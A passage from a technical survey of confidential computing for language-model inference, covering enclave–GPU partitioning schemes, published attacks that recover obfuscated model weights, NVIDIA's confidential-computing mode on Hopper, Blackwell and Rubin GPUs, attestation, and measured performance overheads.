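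This is weaker evidence than Slalom's proof. *SpliTEE*'s privacy guarantee covers a single exchange with the GPU, but the enclave sends data out several times per layer and again for every token it generates. The guarantee weakens with the square root of the number of exchanges, so it is ten times weaker after 100. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that covering all of them would take an overwhelming amount of noise, and relies instead on the failure of its own reconstruction attack, though a better attack might succeed. It also drops Freivalds' test and assumes that the GPU follows instructions. That may be reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but an intruder who took over the machine could alter the model's answers unnoticed.

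Training is even harder, and Tramèr and Boneh left it as an open problem. The weights change after every batch, so the enclave can't keep using the corrections and the values for Freivalds' test that it prepared for the old weights. Weights also vary more in size during training, so a simple conversion to integers no longer works well. A company training a secret model would probably also want to hide its weights from the server.

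### Hiding the weights as well

Other researchers have tried to protect the model from the person who holds the device it runs on, such as the user of a phone app. The data doesn't need to be hidden from the user because it is the user's own. Their partitioned designs run part of the network in the device's enclave and the rest on its GPU. A software company needs similar protection when its model runs in someone else's cloud.

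Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, reviewed the designs published since 2018. They sorted ten of them into five groups according to what the enclave keeps:

- the last layers
- the first layers
- the largest weights
- randomly chosen layers in the middle
- the non-linear functions, with the weights on the GPU scrambled

They tested one design from each group. Slalom was not among them, because it does not try to hide the weights.

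The attacker in these tests could see everything outside the enclave, download public models and put a limited number of questions to the protected one. The first aim was to build a working copy of the model. The second was to tell whether a particular record had been in the training data, which could expose a patient. The table compares the attacker's accuracy with what was possible when the whole model ran in the enclave:

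| Attack | Whole model in the enclave | Partitioned designs | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | 1 | 3.76–3.92 times | 4.24 times |
| Identifying training records | 1 | 1.16–1.28 times | 1.36 times |

Partitioning did little to prevent copying, though it was somewhat better at protecting the training records. The designers' models began as public ones and were then trained on private data, which changes weights throughout the network, so the exposed part could reveal more about the private part than the designers had assumed. Zhang and colleagues also found no split that worked for every model and dataset, because the amount the enclave had to keep varied.

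TEESlice repairs earlier partitioned designs by splitting the model before training. The owner takes a public model as the backbone, adds small private slices and trains only the slices on private data. The slices stay in the enclave, and the GPU holds only the backbone, which anyone could download. Attackers did no better than against a model kept entirely inside the enclave, and TEESlice achieved this with about a tenth of the computation that the other partitioned designs needed. The models lost no accuracy. The approach doesn't help a company that has already trained its own large model and wants to hide all of it.

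*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) splits a language model between an SGX enclave and a GPU, keeping in the enclave the parts that would most help someone steal the model. The enclave runs the non-linear layers, the attention projections, the feed-forward transformations and any LoRA adapters. The GPU receives the remaining matrix multiplications in encrypted form. However, keeping more of the work in the enclave leaves less for the GPU to speed up.

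Many other designs scramble the weights. The enclave shuffles the columns of each weight matrix and multiplies each column by a secret factor. The GPU multiplies by the scrambled matrix, and the enclave then undoes the scrambling in the result with little computation. *Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) broke five widely used schemes of this kind. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) explains the weakness by treating each column as a vector. Shuffling and scaling the columns does not change their directions, and fine-tuning a public model barely changes them, so each scrambled column still points in nearly the same direction as its public original.

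Wang and colleagues proposed a fix called ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column, changing the column's direction. They argued that undoing this was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which much modern cryptography relies.

Liu and colleagues found that the security argument for ArrowCloak ran in the wrong direction. Wang's team had rewritten their problem to look like Learning with Errors, but they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

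ArrowCloak also failed in practice, because all the columns share the same secret arrow, which leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. Liu and colleagues had only the scrambled weights and the public model from which the private one was fine-tuned. In six tests, they matched at least 99.92% of the columns to their originals. The classifiers they rebuilt agreed with the private ones on 94.39–99.54% of inputs.

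Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but soon cancels out the computation saved by using the GPU. On BERT-base, a small language model, the attacker's rebuilt copy agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs when there were 64 vectors. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. But removing the effect of 512 vectors from one of BERT-base's square layers, which are 768 numbers wide, takes about 786,000 multiplications per token. Computing the layer directly takes only 590,000, so the enclave would do less work without the GPU.

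These tests used small language models. The attack also needs the public model from which the private one was derived, so a company that trained its model from scratch would not be exposed to it.

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* described the common scrambling methods in a single algebraic form and presented an attack on the whole family. It also proposed two new building blocks to close the gaps. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, it would be sensible to wait until other researchers have tried to break these building blocks before relying on them.

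At least one system based on shuffling has been tested with real users. *STIP*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, added only 12% to response times in a three-month online test, with no reported privacy incidents. The lack of reported incidents proves little, because a cloud company could copy data from a GPU's memory without anyone noticing.

### Masks used more than once

Some designers save time by preparing a few masks and mixing them in new proportions for each input. The correction for a mixture is the same mixture of the prepared corrections, so the enclave avoids a matrix multiplication.

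The Rutgers University researchers behind *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measured how much this saves. They protected Llama 3 8B using the method of TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and masks the data going into one matrix in each layer:

| Measurement | Fresh masks | Mixed from a fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
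| Throughput, batch of eight | 0.5 tokens a second | 18.6 tokens a second |

The shortcut also breaks the protection. Mixtures of ten masks span only ten dimensions, while the data has 14,336, so most of the data's structure is left unmasked.

The attacker in this study controls the host, watches all traffic between the enclave and the GPU, and can feed inputs to the enclave, which works perfectly. The attack recovered the secret shuffling of one layer in about 6 minutes for the 8B model and 101 minutes for a 405B model. An attacker must work through the layers one by one, so all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The stolen copy scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Unlike the attack on ArrowCloak, this one works even if the private model has no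 public original.

A second attack defeated the checks that two other systems, SOTER and TSQP, run on the GPU's answers. Their enclaves hide test inputs with known answers among the real data. SOTER makes its tests by mixing ten prepared ones, which makes them recognisable. A dishonest GPU could answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' test does not have this weakness because the GPU never sees the secret vector.

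Using more masks, or mixing a random selection of them, only delayed the attacks. The researchers propose no fix and call for new protocols that are fast without reusing secrets.

The researchers attacked simulations, and their case against TransLinkGuard is partly hypothetical. SOTER and TSQP explicitly reuse prepared material, whereas the researchers argue that TransLinkGuard would have to do so to run large models at a useful speed. Slalom and *MirageNet* (2026), a partitioned design for personal devices, also prepare masks in advance, which is safe as long as each mask is used only once.

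Fresh masks are hard to justify, however, when the enclave has no idle time to prepare them. In the Rutgers test, computing the corrections for that one matrix in each layer took more than two seconds per token. The ETH Zurich team ran an entire model of nearly the same size inside an enclave in less than a fifth of a second per token. Much of the difference is because the Rutgers code used a single thread. But even in perfect code, computing a fresh correction takes as many multiplications as the step it protects, so an enclave that must make its masks on demand would be faster without the GPU.

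## How a GPU is brought inside the trusted computing base

The trusted-GPU design uses no masks. Data travels to the GPU under ordinary encryption, and the GPU decrypts it, computes on the plaintext and encrypts the results before they leave. The secrecy of the hospital's data therefore depends on the GPU, which must keep the machine's operator out of its memory and prove what firmware it runs, as a CPU enclave does.

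### Ways of joining the two

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the ways to connect an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) to a TEE, divided mainly by whether the accelerator has its own protections.

An accelerator with its own protections can be the only TEE in the system. The key that decrypts the records and weights is available only inside the accelerator, which either generates it or receives it from a key server that has checked an attestation report. The CPU forwards packets it cannot decrypt, so the hospital need not trust any program on the host. The cloud company can still observe the size and timing of the packets or stop delivering them, and a single flaw in the accelerator could expose all the records and weights. The accelerator must also do every step that needs plaintext, including steps that servers normally leave to the CPU, such as splitting a prompt into tokens.

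Alternatively, the CPU and the accelerator can each have a TEE. The CPU enclave decrypts the records, prepares them and re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 works this way. An attacker tapping the link between the chips would see only ciphertext, but both enclaves hold the records in plaintext, so a break in either one exposes them.

Engineers can also bridge an unprotected accelerator to a CPU enclave. The CPU or the hypervisor must then block all other access to the accelerator, for example by letting only the enclave's processor cores reach it. If the enclave is a whole virtual machine, assigning the accelerator to that machine is enough, but this puts a guest operating system in the TCB. Either way, the data crosses the bus unencrypted, so someone with a probe could read it. The accelerator's memory and debugging features also stay accessible unless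 another mechanism protects them. A bridge that relies on the hypervisor also means trusting software that a TEE is supposed to exclude.

Researchers designed protected GPUs years before anyone sold one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) traces the work back to two designs. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, the unit that takes instructions from the driver. Only the GPU's maker can change that unit, and NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, so Graviton's designers could test their idea only by emulation. HIX (2019) was meant for ordinary GPUs and changed the interconnect between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Cloud companies could not make that change to their existing servers, and HIX did not protect against physical attacks on the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory. Later projects tried to avoid new hardware. Honeycomb, for instance, analysed each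 GPU program for unsafe behaviour before loading it.

NVIDIA could alter its own chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) dates the early release of confidential computing (CC) mode to July 2023 and the general release to February 2024, both for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

NVIDIA has published overviews of CC mode but few specifications, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of how it works. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver, ran it on a server with H100s and AMD processors, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. The account below combines NVIDIA's description with their findings.

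### Starting a protected GPU

Most of the setup happens before the hospital sends any data. Someone first switches on the GPU's confidential computing (CC) mode. The GPU stores the setting in a small memory chip and applies it at the next reset.

The reset starts a secure boot, in which each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier one has verified its signature. On the GPU, this process begins with the Foundation Security Processor, a small controller whose first code is fixed in the chip. Some boards have a separate security chip that also checks this controller's firmware.

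The next link is the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. Its firmware is bundled with the driver and passes through unprotected memory, so the host could tamper with it. The Foundation Security Processor would not start an altered copy, because NVIDIA's signature would no longer match.

The driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, must now agree on a secret with the GPU System Processor over a bus that the host can watch. They follow an industry protocol, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), and use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. With small numbers, the exchange works like this:

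1. Both sides know the base 2 and the prime 101.
2. The driver picks a secret number, 9, and sends 2⁹, which is 7 modulo 101.
3. The GPU picks a secret number, 12, and sends 2¹², which is 56 modulo 101.
4. The driver raises 56 to the power of 9, and the GPU raises 7 to the power of 12. Both get 54.

The host can read the 7 and the 56 but neither secret number. Real exchanges use numbers so large that computing the shared secret from the messages should be infeasible.

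The two sides then derive a separate key for each job and each direction. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. A key exchange alone does not establish who is at the other end, and a hostile host could pose as the GPU, so the VM also needs proof that it is talking to a genuine GPU.

In CC mode, a firewall on the GPU also restricts the host's access to the GPU's control registers, which an administrator can normally read and change through a window of addresses on the PCIe bus. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16-megabyte window on an H100, four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error code with CC mode off, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. The host needs some registers to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what all of the registers that remain readable do, and the researchers ask it to explain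 them.

The firewall also keeps the host out of the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the records, weights and programs. Servers usually contain a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. In CC mode, this controller can read only general information about the card's health. CC mode also disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

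Developers who need the counters can choose a development mode that leaves them on, but NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a GPU in this mode will fail attestation.

### Checking that the GPU is genuine

A verifier program now requests an attestation report from the GPU. The component that produces it appears to be SEC2, another security controller on the chip. NVIDIA identified this component as the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but as SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues point out that both are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference does not affect security.

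NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into every GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs the report, which ties the signature to both the chip and the firmware. The verifier then makes four checks:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver might supply a false one.
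2. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 records of the GPU's firmware and configuration.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, software in the VM marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work. NVIDIA notes that users can also set this marker by hand. The marker therefore does not prove to the hospital that anyone checked the report.

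The hospital is outside the VM, so it needs evidence about the CPU and the GPU together. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that verifies the GPU's report along with the CPU's measurements of the confidential VM. The owners release their secrets only after both checks pass. The verifier can also run inside the VM, but then the VM's own attestation has to cover the verifier. The bootloader fingerprint of a plain confidential VM is not enough for that.

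In every version of this procedure, NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, supplies the reference values and reports which certificates it has revoked. The hospital cannot read the GPU firmware's source code and rebuild it, as it could with an open-source loader. NVIDIA has published the source code for its kernel drivers and some attestation tools, but most of CC mode remains closed. A successful check shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but that firmware may still contain faults.

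### One request, from arrival to answer

Attestation normally happens once, when the service starts, so it does not delay each request. After it succeeds, the model owner's key server releases the key to the weights, and the confidential VM loads the model into the GPU. A patient's record then takes this route:

1. The confidential VM decrypts the record in its private memory, and the CPU turns the text into tokens.
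2. The GPU has no access to that private memory. The NVIDIA software in the VM therefore encrypts the tokens and puts them in the staging buffer, which the host can also read.
3. A copy engine, one of the GPU's units for moving data, fetches the encrypted tokens. It checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into the compute protected region.
4. The software sends the command to run the model, also in protected form. SEC2 can verify and decrypt such commands before the GPU acts on them.
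5. The GPU runs the model on plaintext. Its compute engines can use only the protected region, and any attempt to reach memory outside it causes a fault.
6. A copy engine encrypts each new token and places it in the staging buffer. The VM decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the hospital.

The weights follow the same route when the model loads, and they make up nearly all the traffic. At four bytes per token, a record of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes, whereas the seven-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has 14 gigabytes of weights.

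These transfers use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES-GCM attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver recalculates the tag to detect any change. Each side also counts the messages and feeds the count into the encryption. If the host records a message and resends it later, the receiver's count will have increased and the tag will no longer match. The count also makes identical messages produce different ciphertext, unlike the deterministic encryption that Intel and AMD use for memory.

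A count must never repeat under the same key, so the software replaces the keys from time to time. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support key replacement on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or on groups of eight Hopper GPUs. For the Hopper groups, it told users to get new keys by shutting down and restarting the confidential VM.

Commands need protection as well as data, because a host that could alter them might make the GPU copy the records somewhere else. Gu and colleagues traced the commands that move pages of memory between the CPU and the GPU. SEC2 first verifies a fixed set of signed commands, which opens 16 pairs of secure channels. Later commands travel encrypted through these channels, and the GPU decrypts them inside the protected region before running them. Some control data still crosses in plaintext.

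There is less evidence about the records and weights themselves. They move through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect its encryption keys but could not observe the transfers, and they describe their account of this step as reasoned speculation. For most of the route that matters to the hospital, there is only NVIDIA's own description.

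Most existing programs run in CC mode unchanged. The exceptions include programs that rely on giving a device direct access to protected memory. According to NVIDIA's release notes, for example, CC mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with a GPU without going through the CPU's memory. Operators often use GPUDirect RDMA to spread a large model over several machines.

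When the VM shuts down, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before another customer can use it.

### Why the enclave has to be a virtual machine

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CC mode works with Intel processors that have TDX and AMD processors that have SEV, preferably SEV-SNP, which also protects memory against tampering. They do not list SGX, although the Xeon processors in the ETH Zurich tests had both SGX and TDX.

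A trusted GPU is paired with a confidential VM rather than an SGX process because of where its driver runs. The driver holds the session keys and has the privileges needed to configure the GPU, and an important part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A confidential VM contains its own kernel, so the driver and its keys are inside the enclave. An SGX process would have to use the driver in the host's kernel, which would give the host the keys to all the traffic. The hypervisor also assigns a GPU to a whole virtual machine, not to a single process.

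Engineers could in principle rewrite the GPU driver to run inside an SGX enclave, but NVIDIA does not offer such a driver. The hospital therefore cannot combine a protected GPU with the small TCB of an SGX process. It has to trust a complete guest operating system, NVIDIA's drivers and the CUDA software as well as the model's own program. SAGE, a research system from 2023, took a different approach to linking the two technologies, using an SGX enclave to verify the software on a GPU.

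NVIDIA also supports confidential containers, which package individual applications for Kubernetes and each run in a confidential VM. NVIDIA requires every GPU on the host to belong to a single such VM, so two customers using confidential containers cannot split one server's GPUs. Since August 2025, however, one server has been able to host several ordinary confidential VMs with a GPU each.

A newer option removes the virtual machine. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. It lets developers of the most advanced models run them on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses. The developer controls the whole server, and NVIDIA describes the infrastructure provider as outside the trusted boundary.

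This arrangement suits a model owner who wants to keep the weights from the cloud company, but it does less for the hospital. NVIDIA states that the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted on dedicated hosts of this kind. The tenant here is the model owner, so the hospital would have to trust the model owner's staff not to look at its records.

### Links between GPUs

A single GPU works in much the same way on Hopper and Blackwell. The generations differ more in how they protect data that leaves the GPU, especially when a model needs several GPUs. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection to a whole rack:

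| | Hopper | Blackwell (B200 and B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Staging buffer | Staging buffer, with direct access to follow | Method not given |
| HBM | Plaintext | No NVIDIA statement of encryption | No NVIDIA statement of encryption |

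The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 70B model from the ETH Zurich tests has 140 gigabytes of weights, so it needs at least two H100s. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. These results are computed from the patient's record, and an attacker who intercepted them could learn about the record.

CC mode at first allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which gives a single VM all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed. That traffic is therefore protected only if nobody else can access the links, as with a bridged accelerator. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who could intercept it at the switches or links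 might read or alter it.

Blackwell has encryption hardware built into NVLink. Encrypted NVLink runs at close to the speed of unencrypted NVLink, according to one reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

Blackwell's hardware was ready for encrypted multi-GPU groups before the software was. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed a limit of one GPU per VM. In the forum thread, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA replied that support was coming. The user later got eight B200s working with version 590 of the driver. NVIDIA now lists encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs as a feature of both the B200 and the B300.

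Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA describes the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them as a single security domain. Protecting those links is demanding because they carry data so quickly. VentureBeat lists NVLink bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes a second per Rubin GPU, twice the figure for Blackwell and slightly more than the memory bandwidth of an H100.

The rack also changes which companies the hospital has to trust. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative says the confidential-computing feature of the Vera CPU, which NVIDIA designs, makes the rack-scale TEE possible. The Hopper and Blackwell systems described above pair NVIDIA's GPUs with CPUs from Intel or AMD. With Vera Rubin, the hospital would have to trust one chip maker instead of two, but a serious failure at that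 company could undermine both the CPUs and the GPUs.

### Direct access to the VM's memory

The staging buffer is necessary because the CPU does not let devices access a confidential VM's private memory. Newer technology lets the VM grant access to a device that it has checked. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how the VM does this, and PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the traffic between the VM and the device. The CPU needs matching features, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO.

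With TDX Connect, trusted software on the CPU checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the confidential VM, which makes the final decision on whether to admit the GPU. Once admitted, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly. Each trusted message on the bus carries a marker, and the processor checks which parts of memory the GPU may use.

This removes the extra copying and software encryption, so it should be faster than a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues also see a security benefit, because IDE encrypts everything on the link. With a staging buffer, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide which data to protect and may overlook some.

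Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU, because a compromised GPU may be able to read or change the VM's private memory. With a staging buffer, it can reach only the memory that the VM shares.

NVIDIA plans direct access for Blackwell but not for Hopper. Direct access requires support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. Gu and colleagues report that driver version 590 still used staging buffers on both generations. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in February 2026, with more to follow. NVIDIA later tested a B300 with driver version 595 and named reduced bandwidth between the CPU and GPU as a possible cause of slowdown. This suggests that the test also used a staging buffer, though NVIDIA does not say so.

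NVIDIA's product page for Vera Rubin does not mention TDISP or IDE. The rack connects its CPUs and GPUs through a version of NVLink, so those PCIe standards may matter less there.

### Whether HBM is encrypted

An attacker could tap a CPU's memory modules with an interposer, a device placed between them and the processor to record or alter the traffic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to reach because it is in the same package as the GPU. Hopper keeps the records and weights in HBM as plaintext during computation.

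NVIDIA intends CC mode to stop interposers on the PCIe bus and on ordinary memory modules, but treats more sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Gu and colleagues note that probing HBM would require opening the package, which could easily destroy the chip.

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich write that Blackwell encrypts HBM, but NVIDIA's documents do not support this for the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated in August 2025 to cover Blackwell, lists encrypted NVLink and direct access to the VM's memory as improvements but does not mention encrypted HBM.

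The confusion may have arisen because a reader took a feature of one Blackwell product for a feature of every Blackwell GPU. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but makes no such statement in the entry for the B200. Instead of HBM, the RTX card uses memory chips on the circuit board outside the GPU package, where they are easier to tap, so encryption is more useful there.

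For Rubin, NVIDIA promises to protect the GPU's memory (HBM) but does not say whether it encrypts the memory or only blocks access to it. A hospital that needs encrypted HBM should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing that the exact GPU it plans to use has it. Without that confirmation, the hospital should assume that its records are in plaintext in HBM while the GPU works on them.

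## Speed and cost with the GPU trusted, compared with CPU enclaves

Most benchmarks measure only how much protection slows a GPU down, which is easy to confuse with how much faster a protected GPU is than a protected CPU. A hospital choosing between a CPU enclave and a trusted GPU mainly needs the second comparison. If protection reduced the speed of both by 5%, their overheads would be equal even if the GPU generated ten times as many tokens per second.

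### How much faster the GPU is

In the Google Cloud test by Li, Ma and Yan, a protected GPU ran an 8B model about 37 times as fast as a TDX virtual machine, but the virtual machine was so small that this ratio overstates the GPU's advantage.

For one user at a time, memory bandwidth gives a fairer estimate. An H100 can read a 7B model's 14 gigabytes of weights in about 4 milliseconds and a Xeon Gold 6530 in about 46, a factor of 11. Other tests give similar ratios. *SpliTEE* reports that an unprotected GPU was 14 times as fast as TDX, and Dong and colleagues found one about nine times as fast with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Protecting the GPU would narrow these gaps but not close them. Badly configured GPUs lose roughly 40% of their speed in the tests below, and a GPU that started nine times as fast would still be more than five times as fast after that loss.

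Long prompts and large batches depend more on arithmetic than on memory. *DualPace* (2026), a proposal for sharing work between a CPU and a GPU, compares a 12-core Xeon with an RTX 4090, both unprotected. The CPU could be nearly 100 times slower at a language model's large matrix multiplications when using its older vector instructions, and was about ten times slower with AMX. The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because a full server processor has more cores and a data-centre GPU is faster than a 4090.

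Two studies from 2026 report absolute speeds for protected GPUs under load. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's Anonym, used a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential AI is fast enough to use.

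| Protected hardware | Model | Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral 7B | More than it could serve | 1,239 |
| One H100 | Qwen3 30B | More than it could serve | 820 |
| One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3 8B | 64 | 6,805 |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 1 | 177 |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 128 | 5,717 |

The H100 figures come from a test in which Wang and colleagues sent the Mistral model ten requests a second. In a separate test, the same server completed only about 1.5 requests a second without protection. Requests therefore queued, and the average wait for a first token reached 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it. These waits probably reflect the queue more than the GPU. The throughput figures are more useful because they show what the server could do at full capacity.

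### What protection costs on one H100

Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 on Microsoft Azure and ran Llama2 7B on it with vLLM. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4–7.5%, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. The baseline was a GPU in an ordinary virtual machine, so the comparable CPU figure is TDX's 3–7% loss on one processor.

The percentages are similar but have different causes. Unlike a CPU enclave, an H100 does not decrypt its weights each time it reads them, so it loses time only when data or commands move between the CPU and the GPU.

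Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) attributed the overhead to the same crossing in an early study, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*. They reported an overhead below 5% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Several of them work at Phala, which sells confidential computing.

The most detailed breakdown comes from the University of Virginia. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, a 2025 conference paper, timed each stage of a range of GPU programs. A GPU receives its work as many small programs called kernels (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system), and the CPU has to submit each one. On average, protection lengthened the stages as follows:

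| Stage | Time with protection, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Running a kernel on the GPU | 1.005 times |
| Submitting a kernel | 1.42 times |
| Waiting in the GPU's queue | 2.32 times |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 times |
| Copying data | 5.80 times |

Copying is slow because the CPU encrypts the data in software. One core of the test machine's Xeon could encrypt 3.36 gigabytes a second, and the fastest protected transfer reached 3.03. Submitting a kernel takes longer because the driver sometimes has to hand control to the hypervisor, which is slow under TDX.

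Language models suit these conditions well because their weights stay in the GPU's memory and each request transfers only a few kilobytes of tokens. Training an image network is harder because every step needs a new batch of pictures. Across six networks, Yang and colleagues measured an average throughput loss of 24% with 64 pictures per batch and 7.3% with 1,024. The worst case was unified memory, a convenience feature that lets a GPU program fetch data from the CPU's memory as needed. Kernels that used it took 189 times as long on average because each fetch had to be encrypted.

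Yang and colleagues ran the GPU in NVIDIA's development mode, which a hospital could not use for real records.

Other researchers have measured much larger losses for language models than the ETH team did. Part of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate by dividing by the GPU's speed with protection on. Dividing by its normal speed gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

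Schambach and colleagues report throughput overheads of 35.0–62.8% for an 8B model on an H200, a later Hopper GPU with more memory. These percentages are probably also relative to the GPU's speed with protection on, because a server that lost 62.8% of its normal throughput would take about 2.7 times as long per token, and the largest latency increase they report is 73.9%. If so, the GPU lost about 26–39% of its normal throughput.

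| Test | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3 8B | About 12% for one short request, none for the largest batch and longest text |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3 30B | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Probably 26–39% |

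The remaining differences are real, and a fixed delay per step would explain many of them. If protection adds 2 milliseconds to every step, a 40-millisecond step takes 5% longer and a 4-millisecond step takes 50% longer. Small batches, small models and fast GPUs make steps shorter. Schambach and colleagues used a fast GPU and a small model with 8-bit weights, and their overhead fell as the batch size grew.

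Serving software also affects speed. In the Virginia tests with 16-bit weights, a protected GPU running vLLM was 2.1 to 5.4 times as fast as an unprotected one running Hugging Face's standard library. A service that moved to a protected GPU and switched to better serving software at the same time could therefore end up faster than before.

Attestation of the confidential VM and the GPU together adds about 1.2 seconds when the service starts, according to Schambach and colleagues.

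### Why linking several H100s was slow

A model too large for one H100 has to be split across several, which must then exchange intermediate results. Chrapek and colleagues warn that confidential H100s in separate virtual machines could exchange only about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without protection. They did not test linked GPUs. The lower figure is the speed Yang and colleagues measured between one CPU and one GPU.

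The same limit applies to linked GPUs because their traffic has to take the same route. CC mode blocks the direct path between a network card and a GPU, so the sending GPU encrypts its results for its own confidential VM. That VM decrypts them and passes them to the other VM, which encrypts them again for the receiving GPU. The network between the machines also needs protection, and Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common method.

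Suppose two GPUs split every layer of a model that is 4,096 numbers wide, and the prompt is a patient's record of 1,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, the results for one layer take up about 8 megabytes. Sending them takes 0.2 milliseconds at 40 gigabytes a second and 2.7 milliseconds at 3 gigabytes a second. The GPUs must send results at least once per layer, and they cannot start the next layer until they finish.

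Inside one server, Protected PCIe mode avoids the detour but leaves NVLink unencrypted, so an operator using Hopper has to choose between slow links and unencrypted ones.

### Why unmodified software lost a third of its speed on a B200

Asad and Grunseid ran each B200 test twice on the same machine with the same disks. The only differences were the GPU's CC setting and whether the virtual machine was a TDX one. They restarted the machine before each run, because an early test without a restart had shown an overhead of 16% for a job whose true overhead was 2%. Despite their commercial interest, they published the bad results along with the good ones:

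| Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| One GPU, modified SGLang | Mostly under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, modified SGLang, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, modified SGLang, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

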